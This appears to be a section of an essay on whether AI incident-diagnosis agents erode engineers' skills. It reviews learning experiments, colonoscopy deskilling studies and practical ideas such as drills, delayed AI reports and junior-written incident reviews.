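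Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the average without AI was probably closer to 65%. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both programs, while four people without AI did not.

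The gap between people with and without AI was largest on the debugging questions, which are the closest to diagnosing an incident. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. They hadn't planned to compare question types, so this result is less certain than the overall one. People without AI also scored higher at every level of experience, including seven years or more. If the same holds for incidents, senior engineers who use AI when they take over an unfamiliar service could also learn less.

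Some people in the AI group learned as much as those without it. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six styles of use:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
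| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts hit many errors, fixed them on their own, and scored about as well as the people without AI. The four in the last row had the AI do their troubleshooting and learned the least, which is a concern for anyone who uses AI to diagnose incidents. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI. People who were already lost would have had more errors to ask about, so poor understanding may be partly a cause of this style of use rather than a result of it.

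Participants took the quiz at the end of a session of about an hour, so the study didn't test whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks of using the library. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents that work without detailed questions, because people seemed to think about the task while writing their queries. Engineers don't have to write any query when a diagnostic agent posts in the incident channel.

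### Other learning experiments

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a similar experiment with 55 programming students, found that those who used AI remembered less of the code immediately after the session and later. They finished in an average of 16.4 minutes, compared with 24.1 for the others. Directly afterwards, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of those without AI. In the second test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the other group. Recalling a line of code is a very different task from diagnosing a fault, but people who remember little of a program will probably struggle to explain why it fails.

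Other results are more favourable to AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such experiments, describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Those who had used an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations of concepts. The overview also describes a set of trials with 1,222 people, in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, with the harm concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

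The experiments disagree about whether AI helps or hurts on average, but they mostly agree that people who ask it for hints or explanations do better than people who ask for solutions. The participants chose how to use the AI, though, and the more curious or capable ones may have chosen explanations. To find out whether asking for hints causes the better results, researchers would have to assign some people to ask for hints and others to ask for solutions. If asking for hints does help, incident reports that open with the cause may hinder learning, because they give engineers the solution before they can ask for a hint.

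Junior developers describe something similar in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study. Most said they learn faster but less deeply with AI, and one felt they would "never be as experienced" as programmers who grew up without it. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement things, and asked only about project conventions, business rules and the design of the system. That frees the seniors' time, but it may make them less aware of what a junior has misunderstood. These are impressions, since nobody tested what the juniors knew.

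Programmers may also be getting less practice in the steps of diagnosis while fixing as many bugs. Respondents to a survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they do less stepping through code with a debugger and talking through problems with colleagues, but reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs.

### Endoscopists before, during and after AI

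None of these experiments tested whether experts lose a skill they already have. The closest evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, examinations were done with or without AI depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

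This was an observational study, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

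Even with AI assistance, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the later period, below the earlier rate without AI. The doctors may have become less attentive even with help, or the patients may have been different.

Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who urges caution about blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The review found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

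A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
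|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that those doctors were no better or worse after using AI than before. This is consistent with AI helping them while they used it, without their learning anything from it.

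It could also reflect slower learning. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and one might expect trainees to improve in that time. The trial had no group of trainees who never used AI, so it can't show whether they would have improved without it. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore be temporary, more like a lapse in attention than a lost skill. On-call engineers are closer to the Polish doctors, because they use the agent most of the time and have to manage without it on short notice. Palcuie faces an extreme version of this problem because part of his job is to repair Claude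 when it is down.

Spotting a growth on a video is a different skill from working out why a service failed. A doctor may readjust within a few examinations, but an engineer who has forgotten how requests reach the database has to learn it again.

### The case for AI as a teacher

An AI report can show a newcomer parts of the system she has never seen, as the *ARGUS* participant found with the messaging system. It can list the relevant logs, include the query that found the fault, and explain how two services depend on each other when no senior colleague is awake to help. The engineer can then ask follow-up questions, which is roughly what the best learners in the Trio experiment did.

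AI may also let people attempt work they would otherwise avoid. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills in the process. However, the question encouraged such answers, and 45% still described doing familiar work faster.

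Elizabeth and Palcuie both worry about engineers losing practice, but Palcuie also argues that some of that loss is worthwhile. He argues that engineers make more difference by preventing a whole class of incidents than by fixing one more, and that an AI that handled the standard fixes would free them to work on prevention. An experienced engineer probably learns very little from fixing the tenth full disk of the year.

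The time saved may be small, however. At five minutes per routine alert, the top of the ARGUS engineers' estimate, the saving is two hours a year for the 24 routine incidents in the example. An agent that takes the page could offer more, because it would also let the engineer stay asleep. But Palcuie notes that being paged gives engineers a strong reason to fix the underlying problem. That reason would weaken if the AI handled the pages.

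### Telling learning from assisted performance

Consider two invented newcomers, P and Q, and the share of incidents whose cause they identify correctly:

| | First month | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| P with AI | 70% | 85% |
| P without AI | 30% | 35% |
| Q with AI | 70% | 85% |
| Q without AI | 30% | 65% |

Their work records would look identical, because nobody records the second and fourth rows. Yao (2026) makes this argument about competitive programmers in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, which followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output even though one used AI to practise and the other used it to avoid practising. Yao's evidence suggests that contests that are supervised in person and ban AI admit only those who used it to practise.

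A useful test for on-call engineers would have them diagnose unfamiliar faults without AI, some weeks after they last worked on the service. It should score whether they can explain the cause, because a restart can clear an alert even if nobody understands the fault. *AI Cosmos* (2026) found a comparable problem in a programming course, where learners with similar test scores differed in whether they had mastered the algorithm. Someone also has to supervise the test, because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions.

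One company would struggle to measure on its own how AI affects junior engineers' diagnostic skill. Suppose it gives AI to five of its ten new engineers, and after a year all ten diagnose six planted faults each without AI. If the AI group gets 15 of 30 right and the other group gets 21, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. Several companies could get a clearer answer by running the same test and combining their results.

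Companies that are trying out an agent like Resolve AI's could collect some of this with little extra work. Before the agent takes over, it investigates every page and records what it would have done, while engineers respond as usual. If the engineers don't see its conclusions, their diagnoses from those weeks are a baseline for their unaided skill. The company could repeat the exercise a year later.

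### Keeping engineers in practice

*Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, quotes her remark that, in perhaps the final irony, the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. A company whose agent is nearly always right will find this expense hardest to justify.

InfoQ lists game days (rehearsed incidents), simulations, discussion exercises, and chaos engineering, in which a team deliberately breaks parts of its own system, but it gives no measurements of how well any of them preserve skill. A team that planted three faults every quarter would give each participant 12 diagnoses a year, half of the 24 that the AI took away in the example. At half an hour each, they would take six hours a year. Participants know that they are in a drill, and they only see faults that a colleague thought of. However, a team can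 use a drill to show engineers a wrong AI diagnosis and see who notices, which would be too risky in a real outage.

Elizabeth suggests reserving some real incidents for people even when the AI could handle them. If the engineer in the example took back a third of the incidents that the AI now diagnoses, she would diagnose 24 a year instead of 16. By the ARGUS engineers' estimates, the eight extra incidents would take an experienced engineer at most 40 minutes a year but could take a newcomer to the system up to four hours, and customers would be waiting for some of that time.

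A time limit would reduce that drawback. The junior engineer would contain the damage, then have ten minutes to look for the cause before seeing the agent's report. This resembles the judgement-first procedure, which had mixed results in stopping people from following wrong advice. It might still help juniors learn, since the programmers who resolved their own errors did well on the quiz, but none of these studies tried it with incidents. If even ten minutes is too long, the junior can diagnose the incident the next day from saved telemetry, still without having read the report, and compare her answer with the real cause. The team has to save the telemetry deliberately because, according to Resolve AI, the evidence an investigation depends on expires within weeks.

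Engineers can also learn by writing incident reviews. Palcuie used to have less experienced colleagues write the two- or three-page review of an incident in which they had played a small part, so that they would learn how the system fits together. Claude now drafts his team's reviews from the chat and the call transcript. He tells it to leave a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain, and the team doesn't treat a review as official until someone has resolved every to-do.

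That rule protects the accuracy of the record, but a junior engineer learns from it only if she resolves the to-dos herself. In the checkout incident, Claude could assemble the timeline from the chat, and she could then find out why a nightly reporting job could take nearly all of the database's connections and how to prevent it from happening again.
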